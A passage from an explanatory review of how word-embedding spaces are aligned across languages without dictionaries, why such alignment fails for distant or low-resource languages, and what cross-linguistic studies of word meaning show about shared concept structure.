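| Finnish | 0.4 (0 of 10) | 32.6 (10 of 10) | 32.9 |

The scores for the two methods without a dictionary are average P@1 over all ten runs, including the failed ones.

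In an earlier experiment by the same group, self-learning scored 37.3% for English and Italian when it started from 25 known word pairs, compared with 39.7% when it started from 5,000. Twenty-five pairs determine a rotation in at most 25 of the space's 300 dimensions, so the program had to infer the rest from the arrangement of the words.

### From words to sentences

Researchers soon used induced dictionaries to start training translation systems without any translated sentences. Word-by-word translation is a poor starting point because it keeps the original word order and ignores grammar. In *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017) improved on it by training a single network on two tasks.

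The first exercise is *denoising*. The program takes a real French sentence, drops about one word in ten and moves the others by up to three places, and the network learns to restore the original. This teaches it what French sentences look like. In the second exercise, *back-translation*, the current system translates a real French sentence into English, probably badly, and the network learns to recover the French from that translation. A person wrote the French sentence, so only the input contains translation mistakes. The translations it trains on get better as the system improves.

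One test sentence describes a woman with pink hair, in French *une femme aux cheveux roses*. The induced dictionary translated this as "a woman at hair roses". After three rounds of training, the system translated it as "a woman with pink hair".

The usual score for translations is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. For English to French, word-by-word translation scored 6.3, and the system trained without translated sentences scored 15.1. The same network scored 28.0 when it learned from all the available translated sentences, and it needed about 100,000 of them to reach 15.1. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2017), by a second group working at the same time, reported a similar score of 15.6 for French to English.

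The word matches were essential. When Lample and colleagues removed everything that depended on them, the score on a set of English and French image captions fell from 27.5 to 8.8. They also added a classifier like the one in Conneau's method, to make the network represent both languages in the same region of its space. Without the classifier, the score was 24.1. The researchers trained for shared coordinates here rather than relying on the similar shapes to produce them.

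*Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Lample, Ott and colleagues, 2018) then applied the same method to an older kind of system that works from tables of phrases. This system scored 28.1 for English to French and 16.6 for Russian to English. For Urdu to English it scored 12.3, though it used 1,800 translated sentences to tune its settings. A similar system trained on 800,000 noisy translated sentences on other subjects scored 9.8.

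### What the success shows

A program given two unlabelled clouds of points can match four out of five test words correctly among 200,000 candidates. This doesn't depend on adversarial training, since self-learning and the method in *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes* (2018) also work without it. The structure of the clouds alone can therefore determine many word matches.

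More recently, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) added support for this in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, with a method that rotates one space until its dense regions lie on those of another. They used such a rotation to connect the first part of one simple network that recognizes handwritten digits to the last part of another. The combined network classified 96.6% of the images correctly, compared with 96.8% for a rotation fitted to 1,024 known pairs. For complex spaces, including English and French word embeddings, the method often still needed some known pairs. Earlier programs had aligned English and French without any, so the difficulty probably lies in finding the rotation and not in the shapes of the spaces.

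It is harder to say why the shapes are similar. The reason could be that people everywhere share most of their concepts, which would make Premise 1 most useful, but similar texts could also produce similar shapes. The best evidence comes from Conneau and colleagues, who compared two sets of embeddings using the same languages and test words. Their program scored 45.1% for English to Italian with embeddings from general web pages and 66.2% with embeddings from Wikipedia. The version with a dictionary gained about as much, 18.8 points, only about two of which came from the switch to fastText. The researchers attribute the rest to words appearing in similar combinations in the two Wikipedias. So a good part of the similarity in shape depends on what people wrote about.

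The first translation system by Lample and colleagues used even more closely matched texts. They took a collection of translated French and English sentence pairs, then kept only the English half of 15 million pairs and only the French half of the rest. No sentence appeared alongside its translation, but both sets came from the same sources. The 2018 system is better evidence because most of its text was news collected separately in each language, though newspapers in both languages report many of the same events. A low-resource language may have neither a large encyclopedia nor a large news archive to match the English ones.

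Shared spellings and numerals are a smaller worry. Some methods do use them, and Artetxe's group had earlier started self-learning from numerals alone and reached 39.4% for English and Italian. Conneau's program never compares spellings, and its embeddings contained no digits. Spelling may still have influenced its results indirectly, because fastText builds a word's vector partly from the letter sequences inside it, and related languages often form words in parallel ways. Shared spelling measurably helps translation. The 2018 neural system of Lample and colleagues used word fragments common to English and French. Learning the fragments' vectors separately for each language and then mapping them lowered its score by about 3 BLEU points, but the system still worked.

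P@1 is a forgiving measure because a word only has to be nearer to its translation than to any other word. For English and Italian, Artetxe and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.582 between a word and its translation, even with the best map fitted to known pairs. That is an angle of about 54 degrees, compared with 90 for unrelated vectors. In 300 dimensions this is often close enough to pick out the right word, but the two spaces are still far from matching exactly.

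The fit also varies from one part of the vocabulary to another. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) fits a separate linear map to each of several neighbourhoods of words, such as the one around *multivitamins*. The further apart two neighbourhoods are, the more their best maps differ, so a single map for the whole language can't be the best fit for every neighbourhood. A high average score could therefore hide a poor fit among the words for illness or danger, which are the ones that matter for the mother asking about malaria tablets.

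### Translating between text encoders

A *text encoder* turns a passage into one vector, which is useful for searching large collections. Different encoders produce incompatible vectors, even for the same passage. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea of translating without a dictionary to these vectors. Its method, vec2vec, translates one encoder's vectors into another's without using any passage encoded by both.

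The method uses small networks to map the vectors of both encoders into a common space, and from there into either original space. As in Conneau's method, training uses classifiers to make the translated vectors resemble real ones. Training also requires that a vector translated to the other encoder's space and back stay close to the original, and that translation preserve the similarities between vectors. The researchers trained it on a million passages for each encoder, with no passage in both sets. When they removed either the round-trip or the similarity requirement, the translation they tested failed.

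They then used vec2vec to translate one encoder's vector for a new passage and looked for the same passage among 8,192 vectors from the other encoder. For encoders built on different underlying networks, the translated vector was closest to the right one in 82% to 100% of cases, while comparing the vectors without translation was no better than guessing. However, only 3 of 15 training runs with different random starts succeeded for one pair of unrelated encoders. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training passages, accuracy for such pairs ranged from 1% to 60%.

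The networks in vec2vec can learn maps much more complicated than a rotation, so its success alone doesn't show that the spaces have the same shape. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) provides that evidence with a simpler method, which finds clusters of passages in each space, pairs them by their pattern of similarities, and then uses Procrustes to fit a nearly orthogonal map. This method matches or exceeds vec2vec's accuracy with 60,000 passages instead of 2 million.

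These results provide little evidence about whether different languages have similar concept spaces. In the main experiments, both encoders processed English passages from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers, and the researchers did not test translation between languages. They changed the network but kept the language and subject matter the same, whereas testing premise 1 requires changing the language. Dar's method also assumes that both sets of passages come from the same distribution, which may not hold when speakers of two languages write about different things.

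The vec2vec results suggest that the choice of network affects the shape of a concept space less than one might fear. So if the English and Swahili spaces differ, the language or the texts are more likely to be the cause than the network. The results don't support premise 2, because one encoder's vectors were useless with another's until a map had converted them.

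## Why matching fails for distant languages

Conneau and colleagues had tried their program on six languages. Søgaard and colleagues tried it on six more, and it found almost no correct translations for three of them. They trained the embeddings on Wikipedia with the same software and settings for every language. They also tested a version that was given the words spelled the same in both vocabularies as a starting point and then refined the map.

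| English to | No known pairs | Starting from identical spellings | Eigenvector measure Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 | 2.07 |
| Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 | 2.56 |
| Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 | 3.27 |
| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 | 3.14 |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 | 5.01 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 | 7.33 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 | 6.61 |

The scores are P@1 in percent, and a higher Δ means less similar neighbour graphs.

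The Finnish Wikipedia had only about 12 million words, compared with 363 million for Spanish, so the researchers also tried a Finnish web collection of 1.7 billion words, but the score was still zero. When they changed only the random starting point, however, about one run in ten did as well on Estonian, Finnish and Greek as on Turkish. The program also matched Estonian and Finnish with each other, scoring 29.6%.

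The self-learning method of Artetxe and colleagues is much more stable, but it also fails often. In *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (2019), Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues ran it on 210 pairs of languages (counting each direction separately), drawn from 15 languages including Basque, Georgian, Korean and Thai. For 87 pairs, the score was close to zero in all five runs. *Multi-SimLex* (2020), a large test of word similarity in many languages, reports that the same method produced no meaningful shared space for many pairs. In *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (2020), Marchisio, Duh and Koehn found that the quality of translation systems that start from such dictionaries also fell for dissimilar languages and was very low for a real low-resource pair.

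A score of zero can mean either that no rotation aligns the two spaces or that a good rotation exists but the program did not find it. Only the first would count against premise 1. Giving the program some known translation pairs is a simple way to distinguish the two cases. If it then succeeds with the same kind of map, the spaces were similar enough to align.

### A match the program misses

Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues tested this with 500 to 1,000 known word translations and the same self-learning procedure. None of the 210 language pairs failed, and every one scored higher than it did without the known translations.

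In *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) found how few known word pairs are enough for four languages distant from English by adding pairs until accuracy stopped rising. They then changed how self-learning starts so that it needed no known pairs.

| | Original start | With known pairs (number needed) | New start, no known pairs |
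|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 0.1 | 37.1 (150) | 37.3 |
| Chinese to English | 0.0 | 35.2 (74) | 35.3 |
| English to Japanese | 1.0 | 49.0 (74) | 48.9 |
| Japanese to English | 32.7 | 33.4 (97) | 33.1 |
| English to Vietnamese | 0.7 | 47.1 (137) | 47.6 |
| Vietnamese to English | 0.7 | 57.8 (110) | 55.5 |
| English to Thai | 0.0 | 24.2 (147) | 21.6 |
| Thai to English | 0.1 | 17.8 (154) | 13.6 |

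In the two Japanese rows, the original program worked from Japanese to English but failed from English to Japanese, using the same two sets of vectors. The similarity between two spaces is the same in both directions, so a mismatch in shape can't explain why only one direction failed.

Self-learning improves a rough first dictionary, but Li and colleagues show that it works only if that dictionary is good enough. They measured the dictionary's quality by the average cosine between its first guesses and the correct translations. Below a certain level, self-learning did not improve the dictionary. The average was above that level for Spanish, French, Italian and German, and generally below it for the four distant languages.

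Matching failed for Japanese because almost all the word vectors pointed the same way. A single direction accounted for 97% of the variation, compared with 6% in Spanish, and the average cosine between two Japanese words was 0.99. The method builds its first dictionary by comparing each word's list of similarities to other words, and those lists contain little information if every word is about equally similar to every other. Deleting the dominant direction lowered the average cosine to 0.03.

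The second change was to start with fewer dimensions. Li and colleagues first matched the languages using only the 50 or so directions in each space along which the words varied most. They used the resulting dictionary as the starting point for matching in 100 dimensions, then 200, then the full 300. Chinese and Japanese needed the direction deleted, Thai needed the gradual increase in dimensions, and Vietnamese needed both.

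Different programs also fail on different languages. The next table is from *Beyond Offline Mapping* (Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues, 2021), which ran three programs on the same Wikipedia embeddings without known pairs. The second program is from Hoshen and Wolf's *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation* (2018).

| To English from | Conneau's program | Hoshen and Wolf's program | Artetxe's self-learning |
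|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 0.3 | 0.3 | 61.9 |
| Russian | 0.0 | 59.5 | 65.7 |
| Chinese | 39.5 | 0.1 | 42.4 |

At least one of the three programs works for every language in the table. If the shapes of the spaces caused the failures, all three should struggle with the same languages. A search can fail even on English and Spanish, the easiest pair. Hoshen and Wolf's program reached 81.1% from English to Spanish when it started from the 50 main directions of each space, but without that simplification, the best of 500 attempts did not produce a good translation.

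So the zeros for Finnish, Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Thai show a weakness in the algorithms and are hardly any evidence against isomorphism. The differences in scores after a successful search are stronger evidence against it. In Li and colleagues' experiments, English to Thai reached 21.6%, while English to Spanish reached 82.4%. Known pairs raised the Thai score by less than three points, so a better starting point won't close that gap.

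The broad arrangement of words seems to be more similar across languages than the fine detail. When Søgaard and colleagues used vectors of 40 numbers instead of 300, the Spanish score fell to 50.3%, but Estonian rose from zero to 13.5%, Finnish to 15.3% and Greek to 24.2%. Li and colleagues found that removing dimensions made the neighbour graphs of English and their four distant languages more alike. Søgaard and colleagues suspect that the longer vectors pick up rare peculiarities of each language.

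### Grammar and word forms

Søgaard and colleagues proposed a grammatical explanation. Finnish often uses endings where English uses separate words. *Talo* is "house", *talossa* is "in the house" and *talosta* is "out of the house". Each form has its own vector, so one English word corresponds to several Finnish vectors, and each Finnish form appears in the text less often than the English word.

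Endings alone don't explain the pattern. Estonian and Finnish have more than ten grammatical cases, but so does Hungarian, which scored 45%. Greek has three and scored zero. The researchers therefore also pointed to where a language marks the relation between two words. In "the man's house", English puts the mark on *man*, the dependent word. Hungarian, Polish and Turkish also mostly mark the dependent word. Estonian and Finnish sometimes mark the dependent word and sometimes the main one, and Greek marks both. This separates the three failures from the three successes, but with so few languages, many other traits might do so too. French is mixed like Estonian and Finnish but causes no trouble, which the researchers attribute to its fairly simple word forms. Finnish grammar is also the same in every run, so it can't by itself explain why one run in ten succeeds.

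Grammar could still explain why some languages score lower even with a dictionary. Patra and colleagues' best program, which uses known word pairs and doesn't require an exact rotation, correctly translated 83.9% of test words from English to French, but only 38.1% to Hindi and 39.9% to Korean. Hindi and Korean also had the largest estimated Gromov-Hausdorff distances from English.

Part of that shortfall may come from the test. In *LNMAP*, Mohiuddin, Bari and Joty (2020) gave their program 5,000 known word pairs. It scored 52.7% from English to Finnish but 67.9% from Finnish to English, and 19.7% from English to Tamil but 31.5% from Tamil to English. The test words differ between directions, so the comparison is not exact. Still, a program that translates *house* into Finnish has to choose among many forms of the same word, and the test dictionary may not list the form it picks. The answer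 is then marked wrong even if the program has found the right region of the space.

### Too little text

The languages most distant from English also tend to have the least text, so their low scores might have little to do with grammar. In *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, Vulić and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the size of a language's Wikipedia and the accuracy of the best available map from English. To separate the effects of grammar and the amount of text, they limited Spanish, which normally matches English well, to as little text as a low-resource language has.

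They scored the results by *mean reciprocal rank*. A word gets 1 if its correct translation is the nearest match, 1/2 if it is the second nearest, 1/3 if it is the third, and so on, and the score is the average over all test words. With the whole Spanish Wikipedia, English to Spanish scored 0.572. With about 400,000 words, roughly what Quechua has, it scored 0.037, which is slightly below the 0.054 for Quechua. (The researchers gave both languages a small and fairly poor training dictionary, which is why the first score is not higher.)

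Lack of text alone is therefore enough to make matching fail. Quechua's grammar may also contribute, but this comparison can't show whether it does, because both scores are close to zero.

In an even cleaner test, the researchers trained one English space on the full Wikipedia and another on a sample, then tried to map each word to itself. The mapping was perfect for frequent words only once the sample had about a million sentences. Rare words required about five million, more than most low-resource Wikipedias contain. Two spaces for the same language can thus have different shapes simply because one is badly trained.

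The evidence from Basque is less clear. Basque has no known relatives, but its speakers live near Spanish speakers. The researchers first compared the full Wikipedias, then cut the Spanish and Basque texts to equal size, then chose texts on the same topics, and finally reduced every word to its dictionary form.

| Text | English to Spanish | English to Basque | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
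| Equal amounts | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 |
| Equal amounts, same topics | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| Same, without word endings | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

The gap shrinks by more than half because the Spanish score falls. The Basque score is also lower in the last row than in the first. Vulić and colleagues count the smaller gap as evidence that differences between languages are not the main cause of poor matches. If endings were what made Basque hard to match, removing them should have raised its score. Instead, the Basque score fell slightly and the Spanish score dropped by 0.13. With equal amounts of text on the same topics, the gap is still 0.243, which is most of the original. Vulić and colleagues also suggest that remaining differences between the languages may explain what is left.

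Galician is closely related to Spanish, and its gap disappeared with equal text on the same topics, going from 0.068 to −0.002. Under the same controls, the gap for Bengali and Tamil fell only from 0.101 to 0.065, and to 0.031 when word endings were also removed. Lack of text explains the Quechua failure and the small Galician gap well, but it explains only some of the gap for Tamil and little of the gap for Basque.

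If premise 1 claims only that human languages would have similar spaces given enough text, failures caused by too little text don't count against it. But safety training has to work with the spaces that models actually have, and a space learned from 400,000 words of Quechua has the wrong shape, even though more text would have fixed it.

### Texts about different things

Even large collections of text can fail to match if they cover different subjects. Søgaard and colleagues trained embeddings on debates in the European Parliament, on Wikipedia and on medical documents, with 1.1 million sentences from each. Conneau's program matched English and Spanish well whenever both came from the same source. When the sources differed, its score was close to zero, although these are two of the easiest languages to match. For Finnish and Hungarian, it did poorly with every combination of sources. Starting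 from words spelled identically in both languages gave decent results in many of the cases where the program had failed. Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues found that Artetxe's self-learning also failed completely on texts from dissimilar sources.

Marchisio and colleagues found that translation quality deteriorated rapidly when the French or Russian text came from United Nations documents and the English text came from ordinary web pages. Differences in vocabulary may explain this. Among English words that appeared at least ten times, two halves of the United Nations collection shared 54% of their vocabulary, while one half and the web pages shared only 26%.

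The spaces do differ here, but the search makes them look more different than they are. In their later *IsoVec* experiments, Marchisio and colleagues matched Bengali news with English news and got 13.6% of the words right with known pairs and 11.9% without. When they replaced the English news with general web pages, the score with known pairs fell to 10.5% and the score without them fell to zero. The much larger size of the web collection may have contributed to the drop to zero. Extra English news raised the score with known pairs to 16.0% but cut the score without them to 5.9%, even though the subjects still matched. The three-point drop with known pairs is evidence that the spaces are not isomorphic, but the larger drop without them is mostly evidence that the search failed.

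A mismatch can come from differences in what people wrote about in each language. If most English text about children's fevers came from health services and most Swahili text about them came from everyday conversation, *fever* and *homa* could end up near different words in the two concept spaces, even if both groups of speakers had the same idea of illness. Knowing the source of the mismatch may not help a mother asking about malaria tablets.

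The training software also affects the shape of a concept space. The program word2vec, and its successor fastText, can learn either by predicting a word's neighbours from the word or by predicting the word from its neighbours. When Søgaard and colleagues used the first option for English and the second for Spanish, the score dropped from 81.9% to zero, even though the new Spanish vectors agreed with human judgements of word similarity about as well as the old ones did. Marchisio and colleagues found in 2020 that even random variation between training runs could dramatically change the dictionary and the translations built on it. A language therefore has many possible concept spaces, which vary with the text and the training.

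### Learning two languages apart or together

All these programs train each language separately and then look for a map between the languages. Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, tested whether this separation causes the mismatch. They used a collection of translated web pages, so both languages had the same content. One program learned each language separately and matched them later. The other learned them together by predicting, for each word, its neighbours and those of its translation in the matching sentence.

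Learning each language's space together with the English one made their shapes more alike for all four languages, and by far the most for Finnish. The eigenvector measure for Finnish and English fell from 115.9 to 28.9, about the same as for the other three languages. The share of correct translations rose from 26.3% to 65.2% for Finnish, but only from 65.4% to 68.7% for Spanish. Finnish grammar evidently doesn't prevent a space from having nearly the same shape as the English one. Finnish also had the smallest text collection, with 55 million words on the English side compared with about 500 million for Spanish and German, so a lack of text may partly explain the worse results when the spaces were learned separately.

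The joint program used known translations and pulled them together, so its success is weak evidence about whether the two languages would arrive at similar spaces on their own. It therefore doesn't establish that separate training is the reason matching fails.

A 2021 study by the same group, Ormazabal and colleagues, supports this more cautious reading. It used no translated sentences. The program kept the English vectors fixed and learned the other language's vectors from scratch. When a neighbouring word was in its current dictionary, the program used the vector of the word's English translation instead. The dictionary could come from self-learning, so the method needed no known pairs. From Finnish to English it scored 64.2%, compared with 61.9% for separate training and self-learning. The average gain over six languages was 2.4 points. On the same test words, the 2019 program had gained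 28 points for Finnish. The two studies used different texts, but most of the earlier gain probably came from the translated sentences.

### Changing the shape, or bending the map

*IsoVec* tries to make two mismatched spaces more alike by reshaping one of them during training. Without known translation pairs, its gains were small when the texts in the two languages were similar, but large when Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil news was paired with English web pages, where scores rose from zero to 13.5%, 13.1% and 6.8%, respectively. Training penalized differences in shape for only the 2,000 most frequent words of each language, but this apparently made the spaces similar enough for the search to find some correct translations.

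With known pairs and similar texts, the best version raised the score from 15.2% to 16.9% for Bengali, from 14.4% to 17.1% for Ukrainian, and from 11.6% to 11.8% for Tamil. Marchisio and colleagues also found that, within one language pair, versions with more similar shapes generally did not give better dictionaries. For Ukrainian and Tamil, relational similarity had a correlation of −0.54 with accuracy, though one would expect a positive correlation. Other factors, such as how much text each language has, may therefore partly explain the strong correlations that other researchers found when comparing different languages.

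The alternative is to leave the spaces unchanged and use a non-linear map. Mohiuddin and colleagues first recoded each language's vectors with a small neural network, then connected the two codes with such a map. Given 1,000 known pairs, their program scored an average of 43.4% in both directions over ten languages they classed as low-resource. The best earlier program averaged 38.2% with the same pairs.

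Little of that gain seems to come from using a non-linear map. With a linear map between the two codes, the score from English to Tamil fell only from 17.6% to 16.6%, and the Bengali score from 18.4% to 18.0%. The recoding networks were still non-linear, and replacing them with linear ones lowered the Tamil score by about three points but raised the Spanish score from 80.1% to 83.2%. From English to Hindi, Artetxe's self-learning scored 39.7% with a linear map and no known pairs, while the non-linear program scored 37.1% with 1,000 known pairs.

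Tamil remains one of the hardest cases. Self-learning without known word pairs scores zero in both directions. This looks like another search failure, since known pairs bring the score well above zero. But even with 5,000 known pairs and a nonlinear map, four out of five English test words get a wrong Tamil translation. The errors could come from poor Tamil vectors, gaps in the test dictionary, or real differences in how speakers of the two languages divide up meanings, and dictionary induction can't distinguish between these causes.

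## How far human languages agree on word meanings

English has separate words for *foot* and *leg*, while Belhare, a language of Nepal, uses *laŋ* for both. In *Universal and cultural factors shape body part vocabularies*, Tjuka, Forkel and List (2024) found a single word for foot and leg in 322 of 1,028 language varieties, and a single word for hand and arm in 255. These differences are part of the languages themselves, so even ideal data and training would not give all languages identical concept spaces. But premise 1 requires only that the spaces have nearly the same shape, so whether it holds depends on how large such differences are and which concepts they affect.

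### One word for several concepts

When a language uses one word for two concepts, linguists say it *colexifies* them. Concepts that share a word in many unrelated languages are probably similar in meaning, so researchers can measure similarity from dictionaries, without word vectors.

Youn, Sutton and colleagues (2015), in *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics*, looked up 22 concepts from nature, such as sun, sea, stone and ash, in dictionaries of 81 languages from different families and regions. They then translated every word they found back into a European language to see which concepts share a word. The Lakhota word *wi*, for example, links "sun" with "moon" and "month" because it means all three. In Japanese, "sun" is linked to divinity and time, and in !Xóõ, a language of southern Africa, it is linked to thirst and daytime. Adding up the links over all 81 languages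 produced three clusters. One contains water-related concepts, another connects stone with mountains, and a looser one connects earth and sky and includes fire, wind, day and year.

The researchers then grouped the languages by region, climate, landscape and literary tradition. For each group they arranged the 22 concepts in a tree, with similar concepts on nearby branches. They compared the trees by taking three concepts at a time and checking which two were closest. In every group, sea and salt were closer to each other than either was to the sun. The trees matched more closely than expected by chance, and groups from different regions or climates differed no more than groups picked at random. Youn and colleagues concluded that the structure comes mainly from universal features of human thought and language.

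Their numbers support a weaker claim, that the structure is real but only loosely shared. The trees for the Americas and Oceania differed on 56% of the sets of three concepts. If the concepts were shuffled, the trees would differ on about 67%, because only one of the three ways to group each set would match. With only 22 concepts and small samples of languages (20 from Eurasia, for instance), the study could easily have missed an effect of culture or climate. Liang, Xu and Ran (2024), in *Shared structure of fundamental human experience revealed by polysemy network*, extended the dictionary method to 60 basic words in 61 languages and also concluded that the connections are largely shared. In their network, words for body parts and movements often link distant areas of meaning.

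### What a one-to-one map loses

For example, the Persian word *ænduh* covers both grief and regret, while the word *dard* in a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, covers both grief and anxiety (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019, *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*).

In a space of word vectors, Persian *ænduh* is a single point, while English *grief* and *regret* are two separate points, so a map from the Persian space to the English one cannot send *ænduh* to both. Suppose the English vectors are (1, 0) for *grief* and (0, 1) for *regret*, and that Persian writers use *ænduh* for grief three times out of four and for regret the rest of the time. If its vector is a weighted average of the two uses, even a very good map will put it at about (0.75, 0.25), where its cosine is 0.95 with *grief* and 0.32 with *regret*. A program that picks the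 nearest word will translate *ænduh* as "grief" every time. This will count as correct against a test dictionary, although a quarter of the uses meant regret.

The losses can add up. A program could translate *regret* as *ænduh*, *ænduh* as *dard*, and *dard* as "anxiety". Each step is a correct translation, but "anxiety" doesn't mean the same thing as *regret*.

This is less of a problem for a language model's hidden states, because they reflect the surrounding words, which may show which feeling the writer means. But a Persian sentence can be ambiguous where an English translator has to choose one feeling.

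A model that handles many languages might also carry one language's groupings into another. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) examines 5,050 pairs of basic concepts in NLLB-200, a translation model for about 200 languages. Pairs that share a word in some of the world's languages are closer together in the model, even in languages that use two unrelated words, as English does with *tree* and *bark*. This could be because the other languages influenced how the model represents the English words, or because tree and bark are similar concepts.

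### Emotions, colours and body parts

To find out how common such mismatches are, Jackson and colleagues collected dictionary data on 24 emotion concepts from 2,474 languages. For each of 20 language families, they grouped the concepts that tend to share words. Anxiety is grouped with fear in the Tai-Kadai family, which includes Thai, but with grief and regret in the Austroasiatic family, which includes Vietnamese. They compared families using the *adjusted Rand index*, which is 1 when two families group the concepts identically and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

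Tjuka and colleagues later repeated the comparison with body parts added and with longer lists of emotions (62) and colours (21).

| Average agreement between families | Jackson and colleagues | Tjuka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts | not included | 0.30 |
| Colours | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Emotions | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Tjuka and colleagues also found low agreement on emotions, but they did not find the earlier contrast with colours. They suspect that the colours they added vary more between languages. Missing data may also lower all these scores, because dictionaries record few shared words for some language families. When Jackson and colleagues kept only the comparisons that were clearly better than chance, the score for emotions rose to 0.22.

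The families also have some similarities in how they group emotions. Two hundred people rated the emotions on six properties, and two of these predicted the clusters far better than the rest. Pleasantness was the best predictor in 13 of the 19 families that could be tested, and physical arousal was the best in the other six. So languages mostly use different words for pleasant and unpleasant feelings, though some Austronesian languages use one word for pity and love.

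### How people use the words

Dictionaries list a word's meanings but usually not how often people use each one. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, therefore compared usage, with word vectors trained on Wikipedia for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. They took each word's 100 nearest neighbours and checked whether the neighbours' translations were equally close to the word's own translation. For example, the cosine between *beautiful* and *colourful* is 0.55, but between French *beau* and *multicolore* it is only 0.22. The cosine between *beautiful* and *love* is 0.53, compared with 0.32 for *beau* and *aimer*. The alignment score is the correlation between the two languages' lists of cosines, averaged over both directions of translation.

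Two English spaces trained on different texts had an average score of only 0.53, where 1 is perfect. The word *rustle* scored zero, even though both spaces were English. A low score between two languages can therefore come from the method rather than from a difference in meaning.

Thompson and colleagues argue that the differences follow culture and so are not just noise. They compared societies on 92 traits unrelated to language, such as marriage customs and ways of getting food. Word meanings aligned better between more similar cultures, even after accounting for geographic distance and shared history. Culture, history and geography together explained 36% of the variation between language pairs. Societies that get their food in similar ways agreed more on the meanings of words for food and drink, with a correlation of 0.30.

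This contradicts Youn and colleagues, who found no effect of culture. When Thompson and colleagues tried a measure that counts shared words, as Youn's does, the link with culture disappeared in their data too, so the disagreement comes at least partly from the measure. Two languages may both allow a word to mean "sun" and "day", but if speakers of one hardly ever use it for "day", only a measure of usage will show the difference.

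### Within a subject and between subjects

Thompson's method compares only each word's neighbourhood. Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, compared distances across the whole vocabulary, using about 10,000 words and the Wikipedias of 35 languages. They sorted the words into ten clusters by meaning, then correlated the distances in one language with those in another, separately for pairs of words in the same cluster, such as *earth* and *sun*, and pairs in different clusters, such as *sun* and *sacred*.

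Languages agreed more within clusters than between them. Lewis and colleagues conclude that languages group words into subjects in similar ways but differ in how they relate the subjects to each other. The correlation within clusters was only 0.038 higher on average, although the gap grew when they used more and smaller clusters. Part of the gap may be statistical, because words from different subjects are nearly all far apart, and when distances vary little, small errors lower a correlation more. That would help reconcile the result with dictionary induction, where the broad arrangement of distant languages matched better than the fine detail.

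If the finding is right, it matters for the mother who asks about her son's *homa* (Swahili for "fever"), because the finding concerns the distances between subjects, and illness and danger are different subjects.

Lewis and colleagues also used word vectors to retest the 22 nature concepts from Youn's study. For 20 of them, the words' meanings were more similar in languages spoken closer together.

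### Are the word vectors to blame?

Word vectors have the faults of the text they are trained on, and Wikipedias in different languages cover different things. The link with culture doesn't rule out this problem, because culture also affects what people write about.

A second set of texts in the study by Lewis and colleagues is better evidence: 38,500 English essays by learners with 35 different native languages, all responding to the same 28 prompts. For every native language, essays by its speakers were slightly closer to each other than to other essays. The gap between agreement within clusters and agreement between clusters was also larger here, at 0.058. But essays by people from one country may be closer because the writers choose similar local examples. The gap was also measured using separate vectors for each group, trained on only about 1,100 short essays, far less text than Vulić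 and colleagues found necessary for a good match.

The most direct check is to ask speakers. Thompson and colleagues compared their scores for 201 pairs of Dutch and English words with people's ratings of how similar the two meanings were. The correlation was 0.33, so the scores explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Averaging by subject raised the correlation to 0.60, so the scores are unreliable for single words but more useful for whole subjects. The measure that counts shared words explained 6.5 times less of the variation in the ratings than these scores did. Dictionary studies avoid the faults of word vectors, but they are not necessarily closer to what speakers mean.

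Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, asked 253 speakers of eight languages to rate 207 basic concepts on 13 properties, including colour, taste, movement, number and emotion. A pattern common to all the participants accounted for 66% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between languages accounted for only 4%. This is the best evidence that people share most of their basic concepts, but the ratings cover only broad properties. People can agree that a rose has a lot to do with colour and smell and still differ on whether it suggests romance. The study also included only people who lived in cities and languages with a great deal of text, such as English, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi.

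Fu and colleagues also found, using word vectors from 53 languages, that languages agree less when word meanings are compared in more detail. The average correlation between languages was about 0.56 when they described each word by its closeness to the 13 properties, and about 0.32 when they used its 100 nearest neighbours. Climate predicted the differences between languages better than culture did, so some of what Thompson and colleagues attribute to culture may come from the environment.

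### Which concepts agree most and least

The scores from Thompson and colleagues vary widely by subject.

| Meaning | Average alignment across languages |
|---|---|
| Best-aligned words for numbers, time and close family | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| food | 0.42 |
| wind | 0.38 |
| dog | 0.37 |
| sad | 0.32 |
| water | 0.28 |
| move | 0.14 |
| feather, branch | 0.12 |

Calendars and counting systems, which people invented, rank at the top of the table for agreement, above many things that everyone can see and touch. Thompson and colleagues attribute this to the tight structure of these subjects. English and Spanish both count in tens, so *five* and *ten* have nearly the same relation as *cinco* and *diez*. Similarly, a few properties, such as sex and generation, organise most words for close family. Nothing comparable fixes the relation between a feather and a branch. However, the languages all come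 from a dataset on northern Eurasia, so agreement on family terms could be lower worldwide.

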